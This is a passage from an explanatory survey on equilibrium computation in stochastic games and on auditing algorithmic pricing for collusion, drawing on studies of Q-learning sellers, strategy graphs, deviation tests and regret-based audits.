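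The program then decides which is true. Games that fit neither description are in a gap where it may give either answer. For example, suppose the pricing game continues with probability 0.39, just below the 0.4 needed to sustain high prices, and we ask whether both sellers can earn at least 9.80. Charging high is worth 9.84 to each seller and undercutting is worth 9.92, and no exact equilibrium gives both sellers 9.80. But a seller gains only 0.08 by undercutting, so "both high" is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.1. The game is therefore in the gap for ε = 0.1, but for ε = 0.01 it is outside the gap and the program must answer no.

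An analyst usually can't verify the promise in advance, but the correctness proof shows what each answer means whether or not the promise holds. A "yes" means that an ε-Nash equilibrium exists within the loosened bounds, and a "no" means that no exact equilibrium exists within the original ones.

The algorithm uses three ideas, which the pricing game at δ = 0.5 can illustrate. Henzinger and Thejaswini's games pay out only when they end, so we change the pricing game so that sellers receive nothing while the market is open, and each receives double its profit for the last month when it closes. Each month has a one-half chance of being the last, so expected profits stay the same.

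The market is very unlikely to stay open for long, so the distant future hardly affects anyone's expected payoff. The players can therefore follow an exact equilibrium for some number of months and then switch to memoryless strategies without changing payoffs or incentives by much. With a largest payoff of 16 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires the probability that the market is still open at the switch to be at most 0.1/(8 × 16), or about 0.0008, and eleven months are enough to meet this bound.

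High prices can still be sustained under this cut-off, although they could not be under value iteration in PRISM-games. A seller that undercuts in month 11 gains 2, but the market reaches that month with probability 1/1,024, so the expected gain at the start is only 0.002. PRISM-games also requires an equilibrium in month 11 itself, where the seller gains the full 2. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein mention the same effect in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds (*Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^{o(logn)}-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, 2014). The only Nash equilibrium is to defect in every round, but familiar retaliation strategies are ε-Nash equilibria, and ε approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

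**Characteristic vectors.** A strategy with eleven months of memory is a very large object, but the algorithm needs only two numbers per player. The first is what the player earns by following the strategies, and the second is the most it could earn by deviating. The two numbers are 12 and 12 for "charge low for ever once somebody has", 12 and 12.67 for the one-month punishment, and 6 and 6 for "always charge low". The strategies are an ε-Nash equilibrium if the second number exceeds the first by at most ε for every player.

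The possible vectors form a continuous set, so the algorithm divides the space into small cubes and records which ones contain a vector that the players can achieve. It starts with memoryless strategies and works backwards one month at a time. For each cube, it checks whether some choice of probabilities this month, followed by vectors already recorded for next month, gives a vector in that cube. Each month adds a rounding error of at most one cube's width.

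This procedure also records bad outcomes, which is its main advantage over keeping only the best equilibrium in each state. In the two-month market, for example, it would keep the zero-profit equilibrium that the sellers need as a threat.

The algorithm takes exponential time and is impractical for real markets as it stands. Even for this pricing game, the smallest possible, the cubes have to be about 0.004 wide, which gives 7,680 intervals along each of four axes and about 3.5 million billion cubes. Henzinger and Thejaswini state that the running time is polynomial in the number of digits of ε, but this seems too optimistic for the construction they describe. Making ε ten times smaller makes each cube at least ten times narrower, which with two players means at least 10,000 times as many cubes. The total time is still exponential in the size of the input.

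They also prove that the approximate problem is PSPACE-hard, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm very unlikely. The proof encodes a logical puzzle in which chance and a player called Eve take turns setting variables to true or false. Chance then picks a condition, and Eve has to name a setting that satisfies it. If the setting she names contradicts an earlier one, another player would have done better by ending the game at that point, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

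For a puzzle with *n* variables and *m* conditions, the proof uses an error of ε = 1/(3 × 2ⁿ × *m* + 1). With 20 variables and 50 conditions, ε is less than a hundred-millionth, so the result does not show that the problem is still hard when an error of one cent is allowed. Nobody knows whether a program could solve the approximate problem with polynomial memory, or whether any algorithm exists for games that may never end.

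### Players who consider only extremes

Changing what the players want can make even the exact problem decidable. Henzinger and Thejaswini study pessimists, who judge a strategy by the worst payoff that has any chance of occurring, and optimists, who judge it by the best. In stopping games, deciding whether such players have an equilibrium within given bounds is NP-complete, even when they move simultaneously and may use memory. The problem is easier because only the possible outcomes matter, not their probabilities. A program can check a candidate by working out which outcomes it makes possible, and the players need at most polynomial memory.

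These preferences fit few investors or sellers. A pessimist treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything like a certain loss. Suppose the sellers in the pricing game are pessimists, and the market closes after twelve months at the latest. Their worst case is that it closes after the first month, when undercutting a high-priced rival pays 8 and charging high pays 6. The threat of low prices later cannot deter them from undercutting, so they never sustain high prices. Henzinger and Thejaswini call the model a strong idealisation. They suggest studying players who ignore bad outcomes below a chosen probability, but it is not yet known whether the problem is decidable for such players.

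### When value iteration should stop

Even a guaranteed profit, which is easier to compute than an equilibrium, is calculated by repeated approximation that has to stop at some point. The usual rule is to stop once the numbers barely change, but they may still be far from the correct values.

If a market pays a seller $1 a month and closes with probability 0.001 after each month, the seller's expected total income is $1,000. A program that approximates this value in rounds, starting from zero, adds slightly less in each round than in the one before. If it stops when a round adds less than one cent, it stops after about 4,600 rounds and reports $990. The remaining rounds would each add less than a cent but together add the missing $10.

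In this market the closing probability is the same every month, so the remaining error is at most the last change times the expected number of months still to come. In general there is no such simple formula. In *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) therefore compute a second sequence of values that approaches the true value from above. The true value lies between the upper and lower values, so the program can stop when they differ by less than ε.

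The obvious way to compute an upper bound is to start from 1 and apply the same update, but this can fail. In their example, one player is hiding and wants to run home dry, while the other has a single snowball. These are the hider's chances of getting home, where *V* is the chance from the hiding place:

| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Run** | 0 | 1/3 + *V*/3 |
| **Hide** | 1 | *V* |

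The true value is 0.5. Starting from *V* = 0, the updates give 0.25, 0.36 and so on, approaching 0.5. Starting from *V* = 1, they give 1 every time. If we assume the hider's chance of getting home from the hiding place is 1, staying there for another round keeps it at 1, even though a hider who stays there forever never gets home.

Grobelna and colleagues add a step that finds groups of states where play could stay forever and lowers the upper value there to what the player can achieve by eventually leaving. Two earlier attempts at a stopping rule for these games had failed, one because its upper values could fall below the true value and the other because its upper values did not always converge.

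In the worst case, the new method needs a number of rounds doubly exponential in the number of states, but it can stop much earlier when a game is easy. It applies to the probability of reaching or avoiding some states when two sides have opposite goals. An analyst could use it to bound investor 1's guaranteed chance of a share value above $5, but not to bound an expected profit or find an equilibrium. The practical safeguard for a computed equilibrium is to check the finished strategies and calculate their ε.

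### What the computations cost in practice

Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed PRISM-games on the futures market, using a 2.1 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory. The table gives the time spent on the matrices themselves. The market is a hostile third player in the guarantee query, but it bars investors at random in the equilibrium query.

| Query | Months | States | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
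| Guarantee for investor 1 | 12 | 257,301 | 92 |
| Guarantee for investor 1 | 24 | 829,125 | 616 |
| Guarantee for investor 1 | 48 | 1,972,773 | 2,770 |
| Equilibrium for both investors | 6 | 29,703 | 3 |
| Equilibrium for both investors | 12 | 221,713 | 285 |
| Equilibrium for both investors | 18 | 467,497 | 4,326 |

The 48-month guarantee took another 395 seconds of preliminary analysis, for a total of about 53 minutes. The 18-month equilibrium took longer, even though it had less than a quarter as many states.

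The time needed to compute a guarantee grows predictably. Going from 24 to 48 months multiplies the number of states by 2.4, roughly doubles the number of rounds, and multiplies the time by 4.5. The time per state per round is about 14 millionths of a second at both 12 and 48 months. For equilibria, it rises from about 50 millionths of a second at 12 months to 250 at 18. The average number of actions hardly changes between those two models, so neither the states nor the actions explain the increase. An analyst can't safely predict the time for a 24-month equilibrium from these figures.

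The futures market is also an unusually favourable case, because the investors have no choice to make in most states: each has an average of 1.29 actions per state in the 18-month model. In models where players have a choice almost everywhere, Kwiatkowska and colleagues could handle hundreds of thousands of states for guarantees within two hours, but only tens of thousands for equilibria.

Sellers choose a price in every state, and they may have many prices. For a guarantee, more prices mean a larger linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. For an equilibrium, the number of possible combinations of used and unused actions grows exponentially. Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed the search for all equilibria in single pairs of randomly generated matrices:

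| Actions per player | Equilibria found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 27 | 46 |
| 16 | 81 | 2,370 |

Going from 12 to 16 actions multiplied the time by about 50, even though the larger game had only 81 equilibria. Two sellers with 16 prices each have 256 combinations of last month's prices. If every state took as long to solve as the random example, one round of value iteration would take a week. Real pricing matrices may be easier, since the program can discard prices that are always worse than another. But an analyst who refines the price grid to make a model more realistic can easily make its equilibria impossible to compute in practice.

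### Does the search have to be slow?

In each state, a checker looking for the best equilibrium must solve a one-shot, two-player game. Finding the exact equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs is NP-hard. If an error of ε is acceptable and payoffs lie between fixed limits, a method by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta takes time of about *N*^(log *N*/ε²) for *N* actions per player, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. A random sample of about log *N*/ε² actions from each player's strategy is enough to approximate any equilibrium, so a program can try every possible sample. The method helps only in very large games. With 16 prices and an ε of 0.1, log *N*/ε² is about 277, many times the number of prices.

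Braverman and colleagues argued that no algorithm could do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. They convert a formula with *n* variables into a game with about 2^√*n* actions per player. For a game of that size, *N*^(log *N*) is about 2ⁿ, so a much faster way to find near-best equilibria would solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

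In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT". Braverman and colleagues assumed the hypothesis when they proved their lower bound, so the bound is now unproven. The refutation doesn't by itself make near-best equilibria faster to compute, because the conversion turns formulas into games, not the reverse. The conversion doesn't assume the hypothesis, so it still shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for near-best equilibria would solve 3-SAT in time of about 2^√*n*, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. The refutation guarantees only that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, which allows much longer times.

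The refutation affects other lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis. In *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016) extended the argument to every ε below 1/8 and to related problems, such as maximising one player's payoff.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, studied the easier task of finding any approximate equilibrium, good or bad. His bound uses a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. The refutation casts doubt on this assumption but doesn't settle whether it is true. A computer can quickly check solutions to PPAD problems, so a program can use a 3-SAT algorithm to search for them, and a large enough improvement in 3-SAT algorithms would disprove this assumption too. Golowich (2026),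 in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used both hypotheses in September 2026, the month before the refutation. His sharper bound for equilibria depends on the PPAD version, and a companion result on a related class of games depends on the original.

The undecidability theorem, the PSPACE-hardness proof and the NP-hardness of the exact best equilibrium do not use any of these hypotheses. For near-best equilibria, there is separate evidence of hardness from the hidden clique problem, which is to find a group of points, all connected to one another, that somebody has planted in a random network. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) describes a proof by Hazan and Krauthgamer that finding a near-best equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a small hidden clique, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Braverman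 and colleagues had regarded this as the weaker evidence, because it assumes that the problem is hard on typical random networks, not just on the worst ones.

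## Can a check show that pricing algorithms collude?

A trained pricing algorithm is already a strategy, so an auditor can test it without first searching for an equilibrium. Once the owner stops training it, the algorithm is a fixed rule that sets the next price based on recent prices. An auditor who can query every seller's rule can compute where prices will go and whether one seller would earn more by pricing differently.

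In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learning programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. Economists have disagreed since then about what an audit of pricing algorithms for collusion would find.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

The programs use Q-learning. Each one keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every price. With 15 prices, and last round's two prices as the state, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The cell *Q*(*s*, *a*) holds the program's current estimate of its total discounted profit if it charges *a* in state *s* and chooses well afterwards. After each round, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

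new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × (profit + δ × largest *Q* in the next state).

Here α is the weight on new experience, and δ is the weight on the next round's profit relative to this one's, 0.95 in the main experiment. Suppose a cell contains 5, the round's profit is 0.3, and the best cell in the next state contains 6. With α = 0.15, the new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. This update resembles value iteration, except that the program has no model of the market and learns only from experience. It picks prices at random at first and gradually shifts to the price with the highest value in the current row. The programs are not told to cooperate and can't communicate.

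Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with what later work calls the Collusion Index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Competitive profit is what each seller earns in the one-shot equilibrium, and monopoly profit is what each earns when prices maximise their joint profit. The earlier market with 1,000 customers has the same demand and costs as this experiment. Its competitive price is about 1.47, which earns each seller 223, and its monopoly price is about 1.92, which earns each 337. If both charge the midpoint, 1.70, each earns 304, and the index is (304 − 223)/(337 − 223), or about 0.7. Some researchers use prices in the formula instead of profits, which would give 0.5 here, so figures from different studies aren't always comparable.

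The trained sellers reached an index between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the learning settings. That alone doesn't show collusion in the economists' sense, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes high prices worth keeping. Sellers might also charge too much because they have failed to learn anything better. Calvano and colleagues point to an older experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which some learners had no memory and no concern for the future, so they could not have been deterring each other. These learners restricted their output even more than the others did.

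Their own programs behaved more as theory predicts. With δ at 0.35, too low for the usual threats to work, the index fell to 0.16, and the spacing of the price grid alone could account for about 0.12 of this. Programs that couldn't observe earlier prices also priced almost competitively. In about half the sessions at one typical setting, each program played a best response to the other along the path that prices actually followed.

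At a middle setting, learning took 850,000 rounds on average, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, shortened this to about 50,000 rounds, or six years, with soft actor-critic programs. These use neural networks, so one observation changes the estimates for many prices at once. But the evidence for collusion is weaker. The index averaged about 0.3, while sellers who picked prices uniformly at random would score 0.4. Frick then forced one seller at a time to undercut for one round. Undercutting didn't raise that seller's profit in 36 per cent of these tests, and in the rest the gain was usually tiny. Another type of program reached an index above 0.8 in about 5,000 rounds, but it charged high prices whatever its rival did, so programs can evidently learn fast and earn high profits without any threat.

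### A graph of what happens next

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, look for the threat in the pricing rules themselves. They assume that an authority can query each frozen program for the price it would charge in every state. These prices define a strategy graph. Each node is a market state, here the last pair of prices, and its single outgoing edge leads to the pair that the programs would charge next.

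Reachability is easy to compute in such a graph because each state has only one successor. From any state, the auditor follows the edges until a state repeats. The cycle this reveals is called an attractor, and it may be a single price pair that repeats forever. An attractor's basin is the set of states from which play reaches it. For two sellers with 15 prices each, building the whole graph takes 225 queries to each program.

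Eschenbaum and Meylahn studied what collusion looks like in these graphs using a small version of the same market, with nine states and three prices: competitive, monopoly and the midpoint. In this market, 101 pairs of strategies are Nash equilibria for some value of the discount factor δ, and all of them are known. The attractor with the largest basin is competitive in 28 of these equilibria, partly collusive in 48, with both sellers at the middle price, and fully collusive in 25.

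Three pricing rules show the differences. Under "always compete", both sellers charge the low price after every pair of prices. Under "punish once", they charge the high price after (high, high) and after (low, low), and the low price otherwise. Under "punish for ever", they charge the high price only after (high, high).

| | Always compete | Punish once | Punish for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| After (high, high) | low, low | high, high | high, high |
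| After (low, low) | low, low | high, high | low, low |
| After the other seven pairs | low, low | low, low | low, low |
| Attractor with the largest basin | low, low | high, high | low, low |
| States in that basin | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| States that lead directly to the attractor, including itself | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Largest bottleneck | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Average steps to the attractor | 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.88 |

Under "punish once", if seller A cuts its price from high to middle, it earns 410 that month instead of 337. The state (middle, high) then leads to (low, low), where each seller earns 223, before play returns to (high, high). The cut gains A 73 and costs it 114 a month later, so it doesn't pay if δ is at least 0.63.

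The punishment creates a bottleneck, because seven states can return to the high price only through (low, low). A state's betweenness is the number of paths that pass through it, which for (low, low) is eight, counting its own. When sellers compete, every state leads straight to the low price and no state lies on another's path. Across the 101 equilibria, the largest betweenness is always 1 in the competitive group, and it averages 5.3 in the partly collusive group and 7.5 in the fully collusive one. An auditor can compute betweenness without knowing demand or costs, or even which price is which.

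The method misses the standard textbook form of collusion, "punish for ever", as the last column of the table shows. Two sellers who follow this strategy and start at the high price will stay there, and the pair of strategies is an equilibrium when δ is about 0.39 or more. But no other state leads to (high, high), so its basin contains only that state. The measures use the larger basin, where every state leads to the low price, so the pair looks competitive. Of the 28 equilibria in the competitive group, 27 contain a collusive basin that the measures miss in this way.

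### The graphs of trained sellers

Eschenbaum and Meylahn next trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 prices. They varied δ from 0.1 to 0.95 because none of 500 runs at 0.95 ended at competitive profits, so using that value alone would have left no competitive runs for comparison. Across all pairs, the correlation with the Collusion Index was +0.67 for the largest bottleneck, −0.67 for the number of states leading directly to the attractor, and +0.57 for the average number of steps.

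With δ fixed at 0.95, the correlation between the bottleneck and profits was even higher, at 0.73, so differences in δ do not explain it. In runs at that setting with an index above 0.8, typically 223 of a possible 224 states returned through a single state. Permanent punishment was also rare among these sellers. In 97.7 per cent of runs, the prices at the end of training led to the attractor with the largest basin, so the blind spot would matter mainly for rules written by a person, perhaps with the audit in mind.

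Even so, a correlation of 0.67 means that the bottleneck accounts for less than half of the variation in the index. There is no known cut-off above which a graph is suspicious. Eschenbaum and Meylahn also paired sellers that had trained with different partners. Most of these pairs priced competitively, yet on average 89 of the 224 states passed through one bottleneck. Within this group, the size of the bottleneck had almost no relation to profit. They propose using the measures to screen for cases that an authority should examine more closely, which seems right.

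An authority that knows the competitive and monopoly prices can also use price levels. According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, Zhou (2026) classifies each attractor of the frozen policies by its price and the size of its basin, and studies interventions that remove high-priced attractors. An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), outlines a similar audit. It scores each attractor by how far its average price exceeds a threshold set between the competitive and monopoly prices, and weights the score by the attractor's share of all states.

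Suppose the threshold is a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. "Punish once" then scores 0.8. "Punish for ever" scores only 0.8 × 1/9, or 0.09, although a market that starts at the monopoly price will never leave it. The auditor can find this high price by starting from today's prices and seeing which attractor they lead to, but this doesn't make the structural measures reliable. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn computed them for the highest-priced attractor instead of the one with the largest basin, the correlation for the bottleneck fell from 0.94 to about 0.02 on the known equilibria. To find out whether the threat of punishment keeps the price high, the auditor has to test deviations.

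### Does the retaliation deter anyone?

Calvano and colleagues tested for a threat by forcing one trained seller to undercut its rival for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices rose again. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the test with 1,024 newly trained pairs and found the same pattern. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of them, and the undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent.

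They then froze the programs and forced one seller to *raise* its price. In 960 pairs the rival responded with a price cut, much as it had to the undercut, and prices again returned to where they had been. Enumerating all 225 states showed that 914 pairs have only one attractor, so in those pairs prices return to it after any disturbance. Even tables filled with random numbers produced a return 70 per cent of the time, though it took 14 steps on average instead of 5.

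Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat the single attractor as the key finding. It shows that a return to high prices is no evidence of a punishment scheme. But a single attractor isn't evidence against such a scheme, because all 25 fully collusive equilibria in the three-price game have one that every state leads to. Some genuine equilibria also punish price rises. In one where both sellers charge the middle price, moving up to the high price sends play to (low, low), just as undercutting does.

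Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also ran the previous section's check of a proposed equilibrium on the frozen pairs, and the result was more damaging. Switching to the best plan against a partner's fixed rule raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. At least one seller could gain in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs.

Undercutting can lose money even when a better plan would make a lot, because the seller may follow the undercut with a mistake. The first pricing table, with δ = 0.5, gives a simple example. Suppose seller B answers an undercut with one month of low prices and then returns to the high price. Seller A has learned nothing useful about this situation, so after undercutting it returns to the high price at once, while B is still charging low. A earns 8 and then 1, worth 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 8.5 over the two months. Had it never undercut, it would have earned 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 9,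 so B's threat seems to work. But if A also charges low in the second month, it earns 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 9.5, which is more than it would have earned by never undercutting.

Trained programs are likely to make such mistakes because exploration stops as they settle down, so they get little training in states away from their usual prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested the trained sellers against an opponent that charges a cooperative price until someone undercuts it and then punishes for ever. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the sellers had undercut it.

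These results appear to conflict with the report by Calvano and colleagues that about half their sessions ended in equilibrium, with an average loss from imperfect play of 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier calculation as covering only states on the normal path and allowing only one changed price before the program returns to its own rule. If so, both results can be true. This reading is somewhat uncertain, because the published description refers to computing best responses, which would include longer plans. Most of the new pairs also trained for a fixed two million rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs' choices stopped changing. Five pairs retrained in that way could still be exploited for an average gain of 10.4 per cent, but five is a small sample.

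The same caution applies to Frick's result, which rests mainly on single undercuts. When Frick repeated the unprofitable undercuts for five consecutive rounds, 83 per cent remained unprofitable. The retaliation therefore looks more robust than in the Q-learning pairs, but nobody has reported the best possible strategy against these sellers.

### Sellers that trained apart

If a seller has learned a strategy for keeping prices high, it should be able to use that strategy with a new partner. Three groups of researchers have tried this with Q-learning sellers:

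| | Index with the training partner | Index with a new partner | Basis of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, learning left on | 0.85 | about 0.20 at first | profit |
| Eschenbaum and Meylahn, frozen | 0.65 | 0.14 | profit |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, frozen | 0.67 | 0.13 | price |

The drop is large in every case. It is just as large when both sellers come from pairs that had settled on the same price, so disagreement over the price level alone doesn't explain it. The new partners lack a shared set of responses that leads back to that price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the convention belongs to the pair and that neither seller has it alone.

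They also mention an earlier experiment in which high prices did survive a change of partner, even though each program observed only its own last price. Such a program can't detect that its rival has undercut it, so it can't retaliate. High prices that survive re-matching therefore don't prove a threat of retaliation either.

In a real market, sellers would probably keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues let learning continue, the new partners recovered part of their profits over tens of thousands of rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) ask whether sellers would choose to let this happen. In their experiment, each seller picks a type of pretrained policy, ranging from competitive to robustly collusive, and how fast the policy adapts. It then plays 10,000 rounds against a separately trained seller, which is about three months if prices change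 every 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues treat these choices as a game and compute its equilibria from simulated profits.

When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, one equilibrium of this game led to an index of about 0.7 and another to about 0.5. When one seller's cost was 0.8, high prices no longer persisted, because the lower-cost seller did better with competitive policies. Calvano and colleagues had found substantial collusion between sellers with unequal costs, but they gave both sellers the same learning settings. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats in any pair of pretrained policies, even though some pairs kept prices high.

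Breaking up a pair of pricing algorithms, for instance by making one firm retrain its software, is likely to lower prices for a while. How long prices stay lower depends on how quickly the sellers adapt and how similar they are.

### Are high prices without an equilibrium collusion?

Calvano and colleagues say no, for a practical reason. If high prices result from poor optimisation, a firm that notices will replace its software, and the problem should disappear without a regulator. Prices that are best responses to each other will last. On this view, the 17.5 per cent matters a great deal because it is what the first seller to use a better program would gain.

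Customers could wait a long time for a seller to find the profitable plan. To find it, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso needed the rival's complete pricing rule, which a real competitor doesn't have. A firm could experiment instead, but that costs money, and a firm that already earns far more than the competitive profit has little reason to suspect that a better plan exists. Similarly, the trained sellers' prices stay high because neither seller tries the moves that would raise its profit.

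High prices harm buyers just as much whether or not the sellers are in an exact equilibrium. An authority that insisted on proof of an exact equilibrium would clear 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, even though their average price is two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. It makes more sense to measure the harm from prices and use the equilibrium check to choose a remedy. Removing a punishment rule helps only if the rule keeps prices high, and disrupting a pair of sellers helps only if they can't quickly settle at high prices again.

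The law adds another difficulty, because a finding of collusion mostly depends on an agreement. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, argues that a collusion framework designed around human behaviour is wrong for algorithmic pricing. The evidence from re-matching supports at least part of this argument, because two programs can reach high prices through a shared history of trial and error without anything that resembles an agreement, and perhaps without even a threat of retaliation.

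### Audits that use only market data

Most authorities can't query a firm's pricing program. Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed in 2024 to audit the data the program collects while it sells. Their approach is based on regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by charging a different price if its rivals had kept their prices unchanged.

In the first pricing table, two sellers who both charge the high price earn 6 each. Against the same high-priced rival, the low price would have earned 8, so each has a regret of 2 a month. Two sellers who both charge the low price have no regret, because the high price would have earned each of them 1 instead of 3. By design, the calculation ignores how the rival would have reacted. A seller that doesn't undercut therefore shows regret whether it fears retaliation or has never thought of undercutting, so the audit can be done without settling whether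 there was a threat.

Under a stricter version, a seller has regret if it would have earned more by replacing one of the prices it used with another every time. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* cites a proof by Hartline and colleagues that the market is fully competitive if no seller has regret in this sense. Its own theorem covers the case where only one seller switches to a rule with no regret in the simpler sense, while the others keep their earlier equilibrium strategies. If that seller's profit before the switch was no higher than the median, the average market price falls to at most (ln *N* + 1)/*N* of the maximum, where *N* is the number of sellers. This limit is 33 per cent for ten sellers but 85 per cent for two, so prices may fall only slightly in a market like the ones in this section.

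The early audit worked only for programs that gave every price some chance of being charged. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) removes this requirement, though the auditor still needs a record of the probabilities the program used to choose its prices. Its experiments show that an authority that knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect high prices.

In the market with 1,000 customers, suppose both sellers charge 1.75 and their unit cost is 1.00. Each earns 317, but either could have earned 333 by charging 1.50 while the other stayed at 1.75, so each has a regret of 16. If the unit cost is 1.07 instead, 1.75 is the better of the two prices and the regret is zero. With a finer choice of prices, 1.75 becomes the competitive price only when the cost is about 1.32. An auditor who can't rule out such a cost can't tell these sellers from honest ones with higher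 costs.

Under other forms of coordination, sellers have no regret for an auditor to detect, even if the auditor knows every cost. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) constructs profitable collusion in which each seller's prices, taken alone, look exactly as they would in a competitive market. The sellers coordinate only the timing of their prices. The promotion game from the discussion of shared signals can illustrate this. In its mixed equilibrium, each seller independently holds its price two-thirds of the time and runs a promotion one-third of the time, and the two earn about 9.33 in total. If a shared signal instead chooses with equal probability between "both hold", "only A promotes" and "only B promotes", each seller still promotes one-third of the time, but they never do so together, and their total rises to 10.

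A test of average prices can't detect the change, because each seller's averages are the same as before. A regret test can't detect it either, because each seller does best by following the signal. A seller told to promote knows that the other will hold, so promoting is best. A seller told to hold faces a rival that is equally likely to hold or promote, and it earns 4 on average by holding, against 3.5 by promoting. The signal affects only the relation between the two sellers' prices, and a lawful shared service, such as a common data supplier, could have the same effect. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* therefore suggests that authorities ask instead how many independent decision-makers the market contains, and argues that public data can answer this.

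### Overpricing in a financial market

Investors can also keep prices away from their proper level, but "competitive price" means something different for shares, whose value keeps changing. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) models such a market as a stochastic game between a market maker, who sets how strongly each trade moves the price, and a taker, who decides how much to buy or sell. It compares the market price with a fundamental price, which is moved by the same random news but not by the trades. Strategies count as collusive if the market price stays above the fundamental price by at least some fixed percentage in the long run.

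With fixed strategies, an analyst can check this without looking for any threat. Suppose each purchase raises the price by 25 per cent and each sale lowers it by 25 per cent. If 70 per cent of trades are purchases, the logarithm of the ratio between the two prices grows on average by

0.7 × ln 1.25 + 0.3 × ln 0.75 ≈ 0.07

a round, so the overpricing typically grows by about 7 per cent a round without limit. If only 30 per cent are purchases, the average is −0.13 and the market price sinks ever further below the fundamental one.

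Foscari and colleagues prove that a broad class of simple learners, which keep adjusting their strategies in whatever direction increases their own wealth, reach the collusive region in finite time and stay there. The two traders' joint wealth is their cash plus the price times the number of shares they hold, so a higher price makes them richer together. The proof does not involve retaliation. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) identifies two ways in which learning traders sustain collusive profits, and one of them does involve threats, with traders using strategies triggered by price movements.

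In the model of Foscari and colleagues, trades only move cash between the two traders. Their total cash never changes, so their joint gain exists only as long as they value their shares at the inflated price. An investor in the futures market, who must cash in, has a different objective and might learn to behave differently. The result also depends on the traders holding a positive number of shares between them. If their holdings sum to zero, a higher price makes one richer by exactly as much as it makes the other poorer, and they can't sustain the overpricing. An analyst can see which case applies from the rules and the starting positions, before training any agents.

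## Can the rules of a market be checked before agents enter it?

An auditor can test pricing programs only after somebody has trained them, but the people who write a market's rules usually have to decide before they know which programs will take part. They do know roughly what the participants want. A seller, for example, presumably wants a profit, even if nobody knows how its program will behave. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) notes that it can be impossible to model how a person or a complex robot behaves, but easier to identify its objectives.

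Rules don't have to withstand everything that participants could do, so rational verification is limited to what happens when the participants' strategies form an equilibrium. Brice illustrates the need for this restriction with a self-driving car whose designer allows for the possibility that all other drivers conspire to kill the passenger. The car's best strategy is then to stay locked in the garage.

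### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

One good equilibrium is enough to show that a market can work well, but a rule-maker who wants to show that it cannot go wrong has to consider every equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium with low prices, for example, does not prove that no equilibrium keeps prices high. In the two-seller market that continues each month with probability 0.5, "always charge low" is an equilibrium, but so is "charge high until somebody undercuts".

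A program can test the claim by searching for an equilibrium that violates it. The claim holds exactly when no such equilibrium exists, so this is the constrained existence problem with the answer reversed. Finding one high-price equilibrium refutes the claim, but confirming it requires ruling out infinitely many strategies.

Sometimes a short argument rules them all out. Suppose a new rule lets the two sellers change their prices only every second month, on the same day. In the first pricing table, charging high instead of low costs a seller 2 a month, whatever its rival charges. The expected loss over two months is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, so a seller will charge high only if doing so earns it at least 3 more later.

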